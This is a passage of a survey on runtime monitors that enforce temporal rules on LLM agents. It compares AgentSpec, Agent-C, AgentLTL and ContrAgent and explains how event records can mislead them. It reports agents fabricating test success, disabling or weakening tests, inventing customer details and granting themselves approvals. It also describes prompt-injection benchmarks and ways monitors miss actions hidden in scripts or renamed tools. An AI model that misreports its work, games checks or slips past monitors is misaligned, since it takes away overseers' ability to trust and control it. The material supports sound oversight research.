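On its Open Source Blog, AWS has since announced two other ways to run the rules: the Dogwood Local Engine and Strands Box, a sandbox that uses Dogwood. The August warning applied to the reference interpreter, so it doesn't show whether these later tools are suitable for production. Zorz (2026) writes in *Strands Box* that the sandbox checks what an agent has already done before letting it run commands, run code or call other services. This could cover some of what a gateway misses, because a sandbox can also check commands that never leave the agent's own machine.

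In December 2026, AWS released a preview of Greenlight, a service that drafts policies from a company's documents and tool-call logs. *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that teams approve the drafts and Greenlight deploys them to AgentCore's gateway or to Strands Box. Before accepting a change, teams can see which recorded calls it would have blocked, which should help them catch mistakes such as a cool-down rule that blocks every transfer.

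According to InfoQ, the August roadmap includes calendar-based windows, such as a budget that resets at midnight, and rules for handing work from one agent to another. AWS also plans liveness rules, such as a requirement to notify the team after a deploy. The policies described here can't enforce such a requirement because they only allow or block the current call.

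## What happens when a call breaks a rule

Dogwood answers every proposed call with "allow" or "deny". Other systems have more possible responses, and which one they use matters most when an agent is halfway through a task. Suppose an airline's agent is moving a customer to a later flight. It cancels the old booking and then tries to buy a new ticket for €900, but a rule requires a manager's approval for anything above €500. The monitor detects the violation only after the customer has lost the old seat.

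### Six responses and the state each leaves

| Response | What happens to the €900 purchase | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Log | the tool runs | the customer has a ticket, and the airline has an unapproved purchase that someone may find later |
| Warn | the tool runs, and the model receives a warning | the same, but the agent can now report the purchase or reverse it |
| Refuse with an explanation | the tool doesn't run, and the model receives the reason | no ticket until the agent gets approval or finds a cheaper seat |
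| Generate another call | the surrounding program discards the call and has the model produce a different one | no ticket yet, but the agent continues with a permitted call |
| Ask a person | the run waits for an answer | no ticket during the wait, and the fare may change |
| Stop the run | the tool doesn't run, and the agent makes no more calls | no ticket, and no agent working on one |

Logging and warning leave the customer with a ticket only because they let the violation happen. None of the six responses restores the cancelled booking. Stopping the run is probably the worst choice here. Elkoussy and Perez, who developed the rule language AgentLTL, warn that ending a run in the middle of a transaction can leave a system in an inconsistent state. They conclude that the right response depends on the application and may be to undo earlier steps.

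It is often easier to change the rule so that the half-finished state can't arise. The owners could forbid the cancellation until the agent has bought the new ticket. If the airline doesn't allow two bookings at once, they could replace the two tools with one that makes both changes or neither.

A manager who is asked to approve a call may take hours to reply. By then the fare may be higher or another employee may have rebooked the customer, so the monitor should check the call again before it runs.

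### AgentSpec's triggers, checks and responses

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, let the author of each rule choose the response. Their example concerns an agent that can transfer money:

```
rule @inspect_transfer
trigger Transfer
check !is_to_family_member
enforce user_inspection
end
```

The *trigger* is the event that activates the rule, here a proposed transfer. If the *check* condition is true, AgentSpec carries out the response given after *enforce*. There are four responses: `user_inspection` prompts the user to confirm, `llm_self_examine` has a language model reconsider the step, `invoke_action` runs an action the rule's author specified, and `stop` ends the run. In the airline example, `invoke_action` could try to restore the old booking.

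AgentSpec has no temporal operators, so to enforce "run tests before deploying", someone has to program the entire history check separately, for example as `tests_passed_since_last_edit`. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the rules stopped more than 90% of unsafe code executions and all hazardous actions by agents that control robots, with delays of milliseconds. Most of those dangers came from a single action, such as a destructive command, so the results are weak evidence of how well AgentSpec enforces ordering rules.

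### Agent-C's rule language

Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, present Agent-C, which checks a tool call while the model is generating it. If the call would break a rule, Agent-C has the model generate another one. Its language has three predicates for order, where $P$ and $Q$ are tools and $\phi_1$ and $\phi_2$ are conditions on the calls:

| Predicate | Requirement |
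|---|---|
| Before($P, \phi_1, Q, \phi_2$) | every call to $P$ that meets $\phi_1$ has an earlier call to $Q$ that meets $\phi_2$ |
| After($P, \phi_1, Q, \phi_2$) | every call to $P$ that meets $\phi_1$ has a later call to $Q$ that meets $\phi_2$ |
| Seq($P, \phi_1, Q, \phi_2$) | a call to $P$ that meets $\phi_1$ occurs, and a later call to $Q$ meets $\phi_2$ |

*Before* and *After* correspond to "precedence" and "response" in Dwyer's catalogue. *Seq* is unconditional, so a run that never deploys fails a *Seq* rule that requires a test followed by a deploy, even though it satisfies any *Before* rule about deploys. The predicate *Forall* applies to all calls to a tool, and *Exists* applies to at least one.

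The rule that every deploy needs a passing test of the same commit looks like this:

```
Before(deploy(commit = v), True,
       t: test(commit = u), u == v && output(t) == "passed")
```

Conditions can also use the tools' own data, through read-only functions that the tools' developers provide. For example, one retail rule requires a refund to go to the original payment method or a gift card. Agent-C checks this by looking up the order in the shop's database, so the verdict doesn't depend on the agent's earlier calls.

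Chains of *Before* rules can be stricter than their author intended. Suppose a deploy needs an approval, and that approval needs an earlier test. Writing this as two *Before* rules also prevents the agent from seeking approval for anything else until it has run a test. The language also has no operator for "immediately after".

### The solver's test

Agent-C joins all the rules into one logical formula, $\Psi$, and adds the proposed call to the trace $\tau$. It then passes both to an SMT solver, a program that searches for values that make a formula true. The solver has to decide whether this formula is satisfiable:

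$$[\![\tau]\!] \wedge [\![\Psi]\!]$$

The events so far are fixed, and the future events are unknowns. Agent-C allows the call if the formula is satisfiable, which means the run can continue and end in at least one way that complies with every rule. In terms of the four verdicts, Agent-C rejects a call only if the verdict would be "false". Requiring every continuation to comply would be too strict, because an agent could nearly always break some rule later.

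Because the formula combines all the rules, Agent-C also rejects a call that breaks no individual rule but makes it impossible to satisfy all of them together.

### Generating a different call

With an open-weight model, Agent-C controls generation in detail:

1. The model generates the name of a tool. If it writes ordinary text instead, Agent-C treats this as the end of the run.
2. The model generates the arguments one at a time. If a value has the wrong type, Agent-C deletes that argument and the model tries again.
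3. When the call is complete, Agent-C looks up any tool data that the rules need and runs the solver.
4. If the solver finds a compliant continuation, the tool runs. Otherwise, Agent-C deletes the call and samples again, with a penalty that discourages the model from repeating it.
5. If the model uses up its attempts, Agent-C adds an error message to the history with possible reasons, and the model continues from there.

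This requires the probabilities that the model assigns to each possible next piece of text, which commercial providers don't fully reveal. For closed models, Agent-C instead waits for a whole call and, if it breaks a rule, discards it and sends the entire prompt again.

Kamath and colleagues compared the two versions on the small open-weight model Qwen3-8B. The agent complied with the rules in every run with both versions. With the coarser version, the share of tasks it completed fell from 42.1% to 36.5% in a retail domain and from 39.3% to 36.7% in an airline domain. The agent also generated about twice as much text in the airline tasks.

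### What the guarantee assumes

Kamath and colleagues prove that every call Agent-C lets through keeps the trace compliant, and that every run that ends normally satisfies all the rules. The guarantee has three conditions.

The formal rules have to express what the owners meant, and the events they refer to have to mean what they appear to mean. In the experiments, a special tool, *action_confirmed*, records that the user has approved an action. Agent-C can ensure that this record exists, but not that the user agreed.

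Agent-C's check is reliable only if nothing else changes the tools' data before the call runs. If Agent-C confirms that an order is still pending and a warehouse worker ships it a moment later, the agent may cancel an order that has already left. In a real shop, many people and programs use the same database, so this condition will often fail, and the tool needs to check again when it runs.

Agent-C also checks the rules when a run ends. Suppose an *After* rule requires the agent to close every file it opens. If the model writes its final answer while a file is still open, the solver finds that the run can't end in compliance, and Agent-C ends it in an error state, leaving the file open. A stop hook would instead send the agent back to close the file.

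### Agent-C's results

The experiments used τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks in which a second language model plays the customer. It has 115 retail and 50 airline tasks. Kamath and colleagues added 17 adversarial tasks in each domain, in which the customer wants something the policy forbids. They ran each configuration three times. *Conformance* is the share of runs that comply with the policy. *Utility* is the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completes without violating the policy.

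Over all 199 tasks, Agent-C raised conformance from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5. The ordinary tasks alone give a milder picture of the unguarded models:

| Model and domain | Conformance without Agent-C | Utility without Agent-C | Utility with Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, retail | 93.0% | 76.5% | 80.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0% | 42.0% | 43.5% |
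| GPT-5, retail | 91.9% | 71.0% | 73.6% |
| GPT-5, airline | 71.3% | 38.0% | 42.8% |

Hostile customers made a large difference. In the adversarial retail tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 broke the policy in 13 of 17 cases without Agent-C and completed the harmful goal in five. With Agent-C, neither model broke the policy or completed the harmful goal in any case.

The proof predicts perfect conformance, so the utility figures are more informative. Across both domains, utility rose from 66.1% to 69.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 61.0% to 64.3% for GPT-5, according to the abstract of *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* on the website of the machine-learning conference ICLR. (The preprint's abstract gives higher figures, which don't match its results tables.) The gains are modest, and the smallest, for Claude in the airline domain, is about as large as the reported uncertainty.

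Weaker models gained much more. On the retail tasks, the utility of Qwen3-32B was 25.5% without a guard, 9.6% with DynaGuard, 37.4% with AgentSpec and 53.3% with Agent-C. On the airline tasks, the same model did slightly better with AgentSpec (38.7%) than with Agent-C (35.8%). Kamath and colleagues wrote the AgentSpec rules themselves and used only refusals, so the comparison doesn't test AgentSpec's other responses. With Agent-C, Qwen3-32B took an average of 480 seconds per task, compared with 333 without a guard.

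### AgentLTL's trial of refusals and stops

AgentLTL has four levels of response. *Tolerate* logs a warning and lets the call run, and *hard stop* ends the run immediately. Elkoussy and Perez tested the two in between:

- *Block-and-warn* refuses the call and tells the model why. If the model's next call is exactly the same, AgentLTL treats this as a deliberate override and lets it run.
- *Soft-block* also refuses the call, but ends the run after three violations of the same constraint.

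They gave seven models synthetic procedures that needed between 2 and 50 tool calls. The tools did simple arithmetic and had names such as *tool_a*, so a model couldn't guess the procedure from the names. A typical task was to fetch a list of numbers, send the even ones to one tool and the odd ones to another, and add up the results. Each model made 360 runs in each setting.

The compliance score is the weighted share of constraints that a run satisfies. If $w_i$ is the weight of constraint $i$ and $V$ is the set of violated constraints:

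$$C = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i \in V} w_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

The constraints fall into six layers, including the choice of branch, the number of calls and the arguments. The layer that checks the order of the whole sequence of calls had the lowest pass rate for every model, from 11% to 69% without a guard. This is partly because a single misplaced call is enough to fail it. But the layer that checks the order of individual pairs of calls had the second-lowest pass rate for every model, so ordering seems to be the main weakness.

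The two guards had mixed effects:

| Model | Compliance: no guard | Block-and-warn | Soft-block | Correct answers: no guard | Block-and-warn | Soft-block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.596 | 0.867 | 0.530 | 56% | 79% | 33% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.789 | 0.961 | 0.877 | 51% | 91% | 50% |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 0.617 | 0.717 | 0.623 | 33% | 30% | 28% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.735 | 0.823 | 0.739 | 94% | 71% | 64% |
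| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.831 | 0.891 | 0.724 | 83% | 77% | 60% |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 0.909 | 0.896 | 0.937 | 99% | 84% | 91% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B | 0.874 | 0.829 | 0.799 | 43% | 40% | 42% |

Block-and-warn improved compliance for five models and reduced it for the two Qwen models. The Qwen models also made calls in a better order, but their scores fell because they did worse on other constraints, such as using the right arguments and making the right number of calls. Perhaps the refusals made them lose track of the task, or they ran out of allowed calls before finishing it.

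Block-and-warn raised the share of correct answers by about two percentage points on average, but only because DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemma-4-31B made large gains. The other five models gave fewer correct answers than they did without a guard.

Soft-block did worse still. Elkoussy and Perez call it the worst setting for four of the seven models, though their table shows the lowest compliance under soft-block for three and the lowest share of correct answers for five. Ending a run after repeated violations takes away the agent's chance to recover. Most violations were recoverable, since models rarely repeated a refused call. After a refusal for wrong order, they made the identical call again only about 1% of the time.

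### Training a model on the compliance score

The compliance score can also serve as a reward in training, so that a model breaks fewer rules. Elkoussy and Perez trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on 300 simplified tasks, with 16 attempts at each. Half of the reward came from the compliance score, a quarter from the correctness of the answer, and a quarter from the similarity between the model's calls and the reference sequence.

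On the full benchmark, compliance rose from 0.562 to 0.775 and correct answers from 13% to 57%. The average number of tool calls fell from about 50 to 9, apparently because the trained model stopped repeating calls that made no progress. The model had learned more than particular sequences or tool names, since correct answers also rose from 8% to 46% on two kinds of procedure left out of training, and from 23% to 62% when the tools had new names.

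The reward mixed three ingredients, so the gain can't be attributed to the compliance score alone. Training also made some results worse. On a simple task with nested loops, correct answers fell from 86% to 14%, though the test had only seven examples. A trained model can still break a rule, so training reduces the number of violations a monitor has to handle but doesn't replace the monitor.

### ContrAgent's contracts

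A run can also go wrong through no fault of the agent. Xiao and colleagues' system, ContrAgent, represents such cases with *assume-guarantee contracts*, an idea from the design of physical systems controlled by computers. Each contract has two temporal formulas. The *assumption* describes what the agent's environment must provide, and the *guarantee* describes what the agent must then do. In a refund contract, the assumption might be that a policy service supplies valid authorization data, and the guarantee that the agent never refunds more than the authorized amount.

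At each event, a contract has one of three values:

- *Idle*: the assumption has permanently failed.
- *Fail*: the agent has permanently broken the guarantee, and the assumption has not permanently failed.
- *Active*: neither has happened, though the agent may still have a duty to complete.

An operator who reads the report knows whether to repair the policy service or the agent. But a contract stops binding the agent once its assumption fails, so a rule that must hold even then, such as "no refund before approval", should have no assumption.

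By default, ContrAgent refuses a call that would break a contract, but a contract can also redirect the agent to a safer call or send the decision to a person. A refusal names the contract and, where possible, the next step, such as "call check_policy first". This detail probably matters a lot, because agents in the MENTOR experiments tended to repeat blocked calls without it.

ContrAgent can also withhold a tool's result from the agent if the result violates an assumption. That protects the agent from bad data, but as Xiao and colleagues point out, it doesn't undo anything the tool has already done.

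### How ContrAgent performed

Two of the three authors work at Sponsio Labs, a company whose open-source monitoring software was the starting point for ContrAgent, so they have a commercial interest in the results. Only one of their four benchmarks, SOPBench, tested live enforcement. It covers seven kinds of customer service, and each task comes with a written procedure that either permits or forbids what the customer wants. The agent used Gemini 2.5 Flash:

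| Condition | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked | Extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No procedure | 91% | 32% | – |
| Procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.9 s |
| Second model judges each call | 24% | 98% | 1.3 s |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.14 s |

With the procedure in the prompt, the agent refused many permitted tasks, especially under long procedures. When a procedure had ten or more constraints, the agent completed 18% of permitted tasks with the prompt and all of them with ContrAgent. With a weaker Gemini model, the prompt blocked 45% of forbidden tasks, while ContrAgent still blocked 98%.

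These are strong results for a monitor that adds so little overhead, but the conditions were favourable because Xiao and colleagues could build the contracts from procedures that SOPBench publishes in a structured form. The contracts flagged only about 75% of 5,435 recorded runs in which agents had broken a procedure. The researchers attribute nearly all of the misses to requirements that the contracts didn't cover.

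The other three benchmarks used recorded runs:

- *AgentDojo* places an attacker's instructions in emails and other tool outputs. ContrAgent reduced the share of successful attacks from 18.0% to 5.3% across 22 models. A version with contracts learned from the attacks reached 1.7%, but Xiao and colleagues tested it on those same attacks. Since these were recordings, they also don't show what an agent would have done after a refusal.
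- *R-Judge* contains 571 records of safe and unsafe behaviour. ContrAgent detected 87% of the unsafe ones, and 97% of its alarms were correct.
- *τ²-bench*, a successor to τ-bench, measures whether an agent completes the same task in four out of four attempts. Claude 3.7 did so for 25% to 60% of tasks, depending on the domain, but never without breaking a rule.

The last result is less alarming than it looks because it was caused by a rule in the policies that forbids the agent to write to the user and call a tool in the same turn. Claude broke this rule in nearly every successful run. Without it, Claude completed between 19% and 59% of tasks in all four attempts with no violation. For a rule like this, logging the violation seems better than refusing the call.

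Checking a call from the AgentDojo recordings took 0.16 milliseconds on a laptop. The defences that use another model take roughly 50 to 500 milliseconds.

### Why Agent-C and AgentLTL disagree about the cost

Agent-C raised utility for every model, while AgentLTL's block-and-warn led to fewer correct answers for five of seven models. Much of this difference may come from what the two teams counted. Agent-C's utility excludes tasks the agent completes with a violation, so it can rise even if the agent completes fewer tasks overall. AgentLTL's figures count every correct answer, including those the agent reached by breaking the procedure.

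Without a guard, DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered correctly in 94% of runs and followed the right order in 15%. Under block-and-warn, correct answers fell to 71%, but runs in the right order rose to 66%. If success required both, the success rate would have risen from at most 15% to at least 37%. The right measure depends on the task. A refund paid to the wrong account isn't a success, but a correct sum may be useful even if the agent made the calls in the wrong order.

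The rules also left the agents different amounts of freedom. τ-bench's policies restrict certain steps, such as looking up an order before identifying the customer, and an agent whose call is refused can usually ask the customer for what is missing. AgentLTL's constraints came from a single reference run and covered almost every call and argument, so an agent that made a mistake had very few acceptable ways to continue.

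Agent-C's correction method may also help. When it deletes a call and samples again, the rejected call doesn't stay in the model's history, whereas each AgentLTL refusal adds a warning that the model has to interpret. This difference can't explain much of Claude Sonnet 4.5's result, though. Kamath and colleagues ran the model at its least random setting, where resending the same prompt usually produces the same call. Most of the correction therefore probably came from the error message, which is similar to an ordinary refusal.

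A third experiment shows that refusals can add a lot of computation and achieve almost nothing. Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier Tax*, tested two small open-weight models on the same 165 ordinary τ-bench tasks as the Agent-C experiments. The model that proposed each call also judged it, in a separate role. This judge stopped up to 94% of the calls that broke the policy, and the guarded agents used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens as unguarded ones. Yet with the policy in the judge's instructions, the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks without a violation, hardly more than without a guard.

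Many of the violations involved invented details. In one case, a customer didn't want to give personal information, so the agent identified the customer as "John Doe" with the postcode 12345, and the system accepted it. For one of the two models, such inventions made up over 93% of the safety failures in retail. A program can check whether an identifier appeared earlier in the run, as Sah and colleagues recommend. The rule that allows transfers only to accounts the agent has looked up is one such check. Dantas and colleagues caution that the finding comes from a single study that nobody has replicated.

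The Agent-C and AgentLTL experiments had no models in common, so their results can't show how much each difference between the systems contributed. A fair test would run the same models on the same tasks under both systems, and report tasks completed with violations separately from those completed without.

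## Whether the recorded history supports the verdict

Every monitor described so far applies its rules to events, and some program has to derive those events from what the agent did. Suppose a coding agent runs a test command and the program records *test_pass*. If one of the tests failed, or if the tests ran on last week's code, the monitor will let the agent deploy code that hasn't passed its tests, even though the monitor applies the formula correctly.

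### What counts as a passing test

ContrAgent derives its events with a function that Xiao and colleagues keep fixed and deterministic, so the same activity always produces the same events. Someone still has to choose the function. For "run tests before deploying", each definition of *test_pass* below closes a gap in the one above it:

| The monitor records *test_pass* when | What can still go wrong |
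|---|---|
| the agent ran a known test command | the tests failed |
| the command also returned exit code 0, which means success | it ran only one test file, or the code came from another program on the same line |
| the full suite reported no failures | the agent had weakened the tests, or had run them on other code |
| the project's original suite passed on the commit to be deployed | the code has a bug that the tests don't cover |

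In one run recorded in *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests* (2026), the agent issued exactly the same test command four times. The tests produced 16, 3, 1 and 0 failures, with exit codes 1, 1, 1 and 0. A monitor that matches only the command would record four passes instead of one.

Exit codes can mislead too. If an agent shortens the test output with `pytest | tail -5`, the shell normally returns the exit code of `tail`, which succeeds whether or not the tests pass. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar mistake, in which an agent filtered a code checker's output down to a line saying it had checked 236 files, then reported "All clean." A later check found a formatting error and showed that the checker can print the same line when it finds problems.

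Agents sometimes interfere with the tests as well. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave agents coding tasks that a fault in the environment made impossible. In one run, a Gemini 3.5 Flash agent that couldn't edit the source code edited a throwaway copy and disabled the failing test. It is less clear how often this hides a real failure. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) compared four coding agents, which removed 101 assertions (lines that state an expected result) from existing test files, but it found no case in which the agent's version passed while the original tests failed. Running the original tests is still an easy precaution.

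Many checks have no clear result. *FeatureArc* (2026), a coding benchmark, therefore labels an agent's last test result as passed, failed, no tests collected, not run or unclear. In experiments with *Relic* (2026), a system that records what coding agents have checked, 25 runs produced 933 check results, of which 370 were passes, 48 were failures and 515 were inconclusive. The wording of a rule therefore matters. "Never push after a failed build" lets an agent push after an inconclusive build, while "push only after a successful build" doesn't. Relic also refused 26 actions because the agent had changed the code since its last check, so it enforced something close to the stricter test rule in live use.

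### What the agent says it did

A monitor should never record a *test_pass* event on the basis of an agent's message that "all tests pass". The agent's own messages would be the simplest source of events, but they are unreliable. Yang and colleagues found that 162 of 435 work reports by coding agents (37%) contained at least one false or unsupported claim. In one case, an agent reported that its fix was live and healthy, but the health check it relied on showed an older commit. *Failure as a Process* (2026), a study of command-line coding agents, found fabricated success in 26% of failed runs.

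*Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026) tested a monitor on a simulated agent that handles medical records. One rule required an authority, a form of approval, before the agent released a record. The agent had the tool that grants authorities, so it could grant itself one and then release the record without violating the temporal rule. The researchers fixed this by storing who caused each event and accepting only authorities that came from someone other than the agent.

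Even a genuine check counts only if it gives the right answer, as with Dogwood's response events. In an example from *Agents as Software* (2026), an agent checks whether the customer has returned the goods before a refund, and the answer is "not shipped", so the check does not count.

### Recognising a deploy from the command text

Suppose a rule requires tests to run before a deploy. A monitor that misses a test run will block a legitimate deploy, and someone will probably complain, but nobody notices when it misses a deploy, because the rule is never applied. These events are hard to detect when an agent has shell access, because one command line can start many programs.

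Apache Magpie's *agent-guard*, a hook that blocks certain uses of `git` and of GitHub's command-line tool, shows how much work it takes to recognize commands from their text. It splits each line into separate commands as the shell would, so it also checks a `git push` that follows a harmless command. It skips prefixes that only start another program, and it checks text that the agent passes to a second shell. If the shell would have to compute a program's name, for instance from a variable, the guard blocks the command because it can't determine which program will run.

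Its documentation also notes that an agent can write a script in one step and run it in another. The later command contains only the script's name, so no analysis of that line alone can show what the script does. The agent may not be trying to avoid the rule, since writing a script is a normal way to automate a release.

### Typed tools and hidden steps

A typed tool has one known purpose and named arguments, so if an agent calls a tool named *deploy* with a commit, the monitor doesn't have to interpret a command line. Monitors can also convert shell commands into typed events. *VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor for agents that use packaged instructions and scripts. The monitor reduces each call to the action, the named arguments, whether the call succeeded, and a shortened copy of the output. Reading a file then produces the same event whether the agent used a shell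 command or a special tool.

On 152 recorded runs, VIGIL detected 69 of 72 violations and wrongly flagged 8 of 80 compliant runs. When Li and colleagues removed the arguments and kept only the actions, the share of violations detected fell from 95.8% to 63.9%.

VIGIL missed violations when the relevant actions weren't recorded as typed events. In one run, the agent called a script that wrote an archive and immediately deleted the original file. The rule required a check between these two steps, but both happened inside the script, so neither became an event. VIGIL assumes that its record is complete, so it treats a missing event as proof that the action didn't happen. Any rule about absences needs this assumption, but it was false in this run.

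Two tools can also have the same effect under different names. Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues found three tools that could put a record in a forbidden place without triggering the rule against it. They added a test that tries every such tool and requires a refusal each time. The monitor also refused all 33 legitimate requests of one kind because two operations used different names for the same object. One looked up an authority by the recipient's name and the other by the recipient's network domain.

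For deploys, the most reliable remedy is an access control outside the monitor. If only the typed *deploy* tool has the live server's password, a script can't deploy on its own, however the agent writes the command.

### Signed results from a build server

A build server fetches a commit and builds and tests it on its own machine, so the result applies to that exact commit and doesn't depend on the agent's working copy or the command the agent typed. The commit can still contain weakened tests, so the server should take the tests from a version the agent didn't change. The server signs the result cryptographically, which lets a monitor check that it came from that server and hasn't been altered.

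The in-toto project maintains a standard format for such signed records. Its test-result record has fields for the overall result, the configuration, a link, and the tests that passed, gave warnings or failed. Gradle, which makes build software, offers a service that generates records in this format from build data and can sign them. The rule that every deploy needs a passing test of the same commit can then be checked against a signed pass for that commit.

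Other tools can have signed records too, often called receipts. In *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026), the program that runs the agent's tools signs one receipt per call. If the agent claims a search returned five results but the receipt records three, the mismatch is visible. *Epistemic Guard* (2026) has a similar system, whose standard interface offers no way to sign the model's own prose or untrusted tool text as evidence. For permissions, *CATP* (2026) binds each receipt to the exact action and to the policy in force when the decision was made, so a later policy change can't alter what the receipt proves.

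A signature proves where a record came from, but not that the set of records is complete. In *Notarized Agents* (2026), the service that receives a call signs the receipt, so the owner doesn't have to trust the agent's machine. But if the log is empty, the owner can't tell whether the agent did nothing or acted through services that don't issue receipts. Missing records are a problem for the rule "never push after a failed build", because the monitor has to confirm that no build has failed since the last success, and an agent could withhold the failed result. Requiring a signed record of a successful build of the commit being pushed avoids the problem, because the agent then has to produce a record and the monitor doesn't have to confirm that one doesn't exist.

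### When the events are enough for the rule

Ferrando (2026), in *One Monitor Does Not Fit All*, states exactly when a monitor's events suffice for a rule. Let $\mathit{obs}(\tau)$ be the events that the monitor receives from a full history $\tau$, and let $b(\tau)$ be the correct answer for that history. An exact monitor can exist if and only if, for all possible histories $\tau$ and $\tau'$:

$$\mathit{obs}(\tau) = \mathit{obs}(\tau') \implies b(\tau) = b(\tau')$$

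A log that records every test and build only as "shell command" fails this condition, because *edit, test, deploy* and *edit, build, deploy* look the same in it but need different verdicts.

Ferrando demonstrated the condition with scripted runs of an incident-response system, where every external report needs an approval for the same incident. With complete events, the monitors blocked all six unsafe reports and allowed both safe ones. When the events lacked the incident's identifier, an approval for one incident counted for another, and one unsafe report went out. When the temporal monitor received the reporting calls but not the approvals, it blocked both safe reports. These are constructed cases, so they don't show how often such errors happen in practice.

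Discarding irrelevant events can also change a verdict. If an approval is valid for the next six events and the monitor never receives the agent's diagnostic steps, the approval lasts longer than its author intended.

An enforcing monitor should leave its state unchanged when it refuses a call. Ferrando separates attempts from completed effects, so a refused deploy belongs in the audit log but does not count as a deploy. For example, a rule may require a separate test run for each deploy. The tests pass, the agent tries to deploy, and the monitor refuses because a manager's approval is missing. If the monitor records this attempt as *deploy*, it uses up the passing test, and the agent has to test again after getting the approval. A state machine with a permanent VIOLATED state is worse, since one refused attempt would block every later deploy.

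### Five general rules on recorded attacks

In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (October 2026), Nikolaos Kekatos and colleagues asked how much usable history existing agent benchmarks contain. They converted the tool calls in recorded runs from AgentDojo, R-Judge and STAC into events and replayed them through MonPoly, an established monitor for MFOTL rules, without running any agents themselves. STAC is a set of 483 attacks that each build up to a harmful action through a chain of ordinary-looking calls.

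Each of the five rules required an earlier approval for one type of action: destroying something, switching off a protection, paying money, sending data out, or changing a device or configuration. For destructive actions, with $a$ as the action's identifier, the rule is:

$$\mathsf{G}\,\forall a\,(\mathit{destructive}(a) \to \mathsf{O}\,\mathit{approved}(a))$$

A run counts as flagged if at least one rule reports a violation. For STAC, the figure counts only violations at the final, harmful step:

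| Recordings | Harmful runs flagged | Benign firing rate |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 70.1% (1,354 of 1,931 successful attacks) | 29.3% (36 of 123) |
| STAC | 71.8% (347 of 483) | no harmless runs |
| R-Judge | 23.6% (71 of 301) | 16.3% (44 of 270) |

The main AgentDojo runs use an old model, the May 2024 version of GPT-4o. Across all 22 models in AgentDojo's recordings without defences, detection ranged from 48.4% to 91.7% and the benign firing rate from 16.7% to 34.8%. For STAC, three other monitoring programs, including a formally verified version of MonPoly, flagged the same 347 chains. The verdicts therefore follow correctly from the events, but this doesn't show that the events or the rules were right.

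In 52.4% of the successful GPT-4o attacks, a rule fired before the final harmful call, usually one call earlier. In another 17.7%, a rule first fired at that call. A live monitor would have had time to intervene in these cases, but replay can't show how the agent would have reacted to a block. It might have tried another route to the same harm, or failed to finish the user's legitimate task. The rate at which rules fired on harmless tasks only roughly indicates how much the monitor would disrupt them, because nobody reran them with the monitor in place.

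A rule set that flags 29.3% of harmless runs is too imprecise to block calls by itself, but Kekatos and colleagues consider it suitable for selecting runs for human review. That rate is an average, and results varied widely by task. In the banking tasks, the rules flagged 97.4% of successful attacks but also 79.2% of harmless runs, because banking agents routinely make payments. In the travel tasks, they flagged 16.5% of successful attacks and 11.1% of harmless runs.

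The poor result on R-Judge has a different cause. Most of its unsafe records involve private information, false claims or bad advice, so the harm lies in what the text means. Kekatos and colleagues take this as a limit on any monitor that reads only the structure of a run, but their five rules alone can't establish that. ContrAgent detected 87% of the unsafe records in the same benchmark, but it used different rules, so the comparison doesn't show what made the difference.

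### Why the rules only detected risky actions

On AgentDojo, the history never affected the verdicts of the five rules, although the rules look history-dependent. Each of the 6,899 GPT-4o recordings contains a single user message, which sets the task, after which the agent works alone, so the user never has a chance to approve an action. The condition $\mathsf{O}\,\mathit{approved}(a)$ is therefore always false, and the rule fires on every destructive action. As Kekatos and colleagues acknowledge, a list of risky keywords would have produced the same verdicts.

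In the other recordings, a search of tool names found approvals in only 6 of 483 STAC chains and 2 of 571 R-Judge records. Searching the users' messages in STAC for clear permission raised the count to 39, but only three of these came before the harmful step. None of the three benchmarks recorded real timestamps, so the researchers wrote their own logs to test rules with time limits. In one, MonPoly allowed a data export 12 hours after consent and flagged the same export after 48 hours. This shows that the time limits work as written, but not how useful they would be against real attacks.

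To find out whether approvals are simply hard to record, the team examined 1,980 recorded runs from τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark used to test Agent-C. The benchmark's policies tell the agent to get the customer's confirmation before changing anything. In 1,039 runs (52.5%), the customer explicitly gave permission before such a change, each time in reply to an agent message that contained no tool call. Approvals therefore do appear in recorded runs when the benchmark includes a user who can give them.

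No detection rate is available for τ-bench because its runs aren't labelled as attacks or harmless. A benchmark that combined τ-bench's conversations with AgentDojo's attacks would test history-dependent rules much better. A program would still have to turn sentences such as "yes, go ahead" into approval events, since none of τ-bench's 26 tools records an approval.

### Errors in classifying the tools

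The study also shows how a small mistake in the event mapping can change the results. The researchers classified tools by looking for keywords in their names. One keyword for approvals was "ack", short for "acknowledge", which also matched *invite_user_to_slack* and *remove_user_from_slack*. Every call to these tools counted as an approval and stopped all five rules from reporting violations for the rest of the run. After the researchers corrected this error and a similar one, detection in the Slack tasks rose from 40.3% to 63.9%.

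After the corrections, the classification agreed with a person's labels for 47 of 54 tools. Detection on AgentDojo still ranged from 69.0% to 79.9% across four different classifications, and the benign firing rate from 26.0% to 43.9%. A team that monitors its own agent usually has far fewer tools, so it can avoid most of this uncertainty by labelling each one by hand.

### A rule that compares payees

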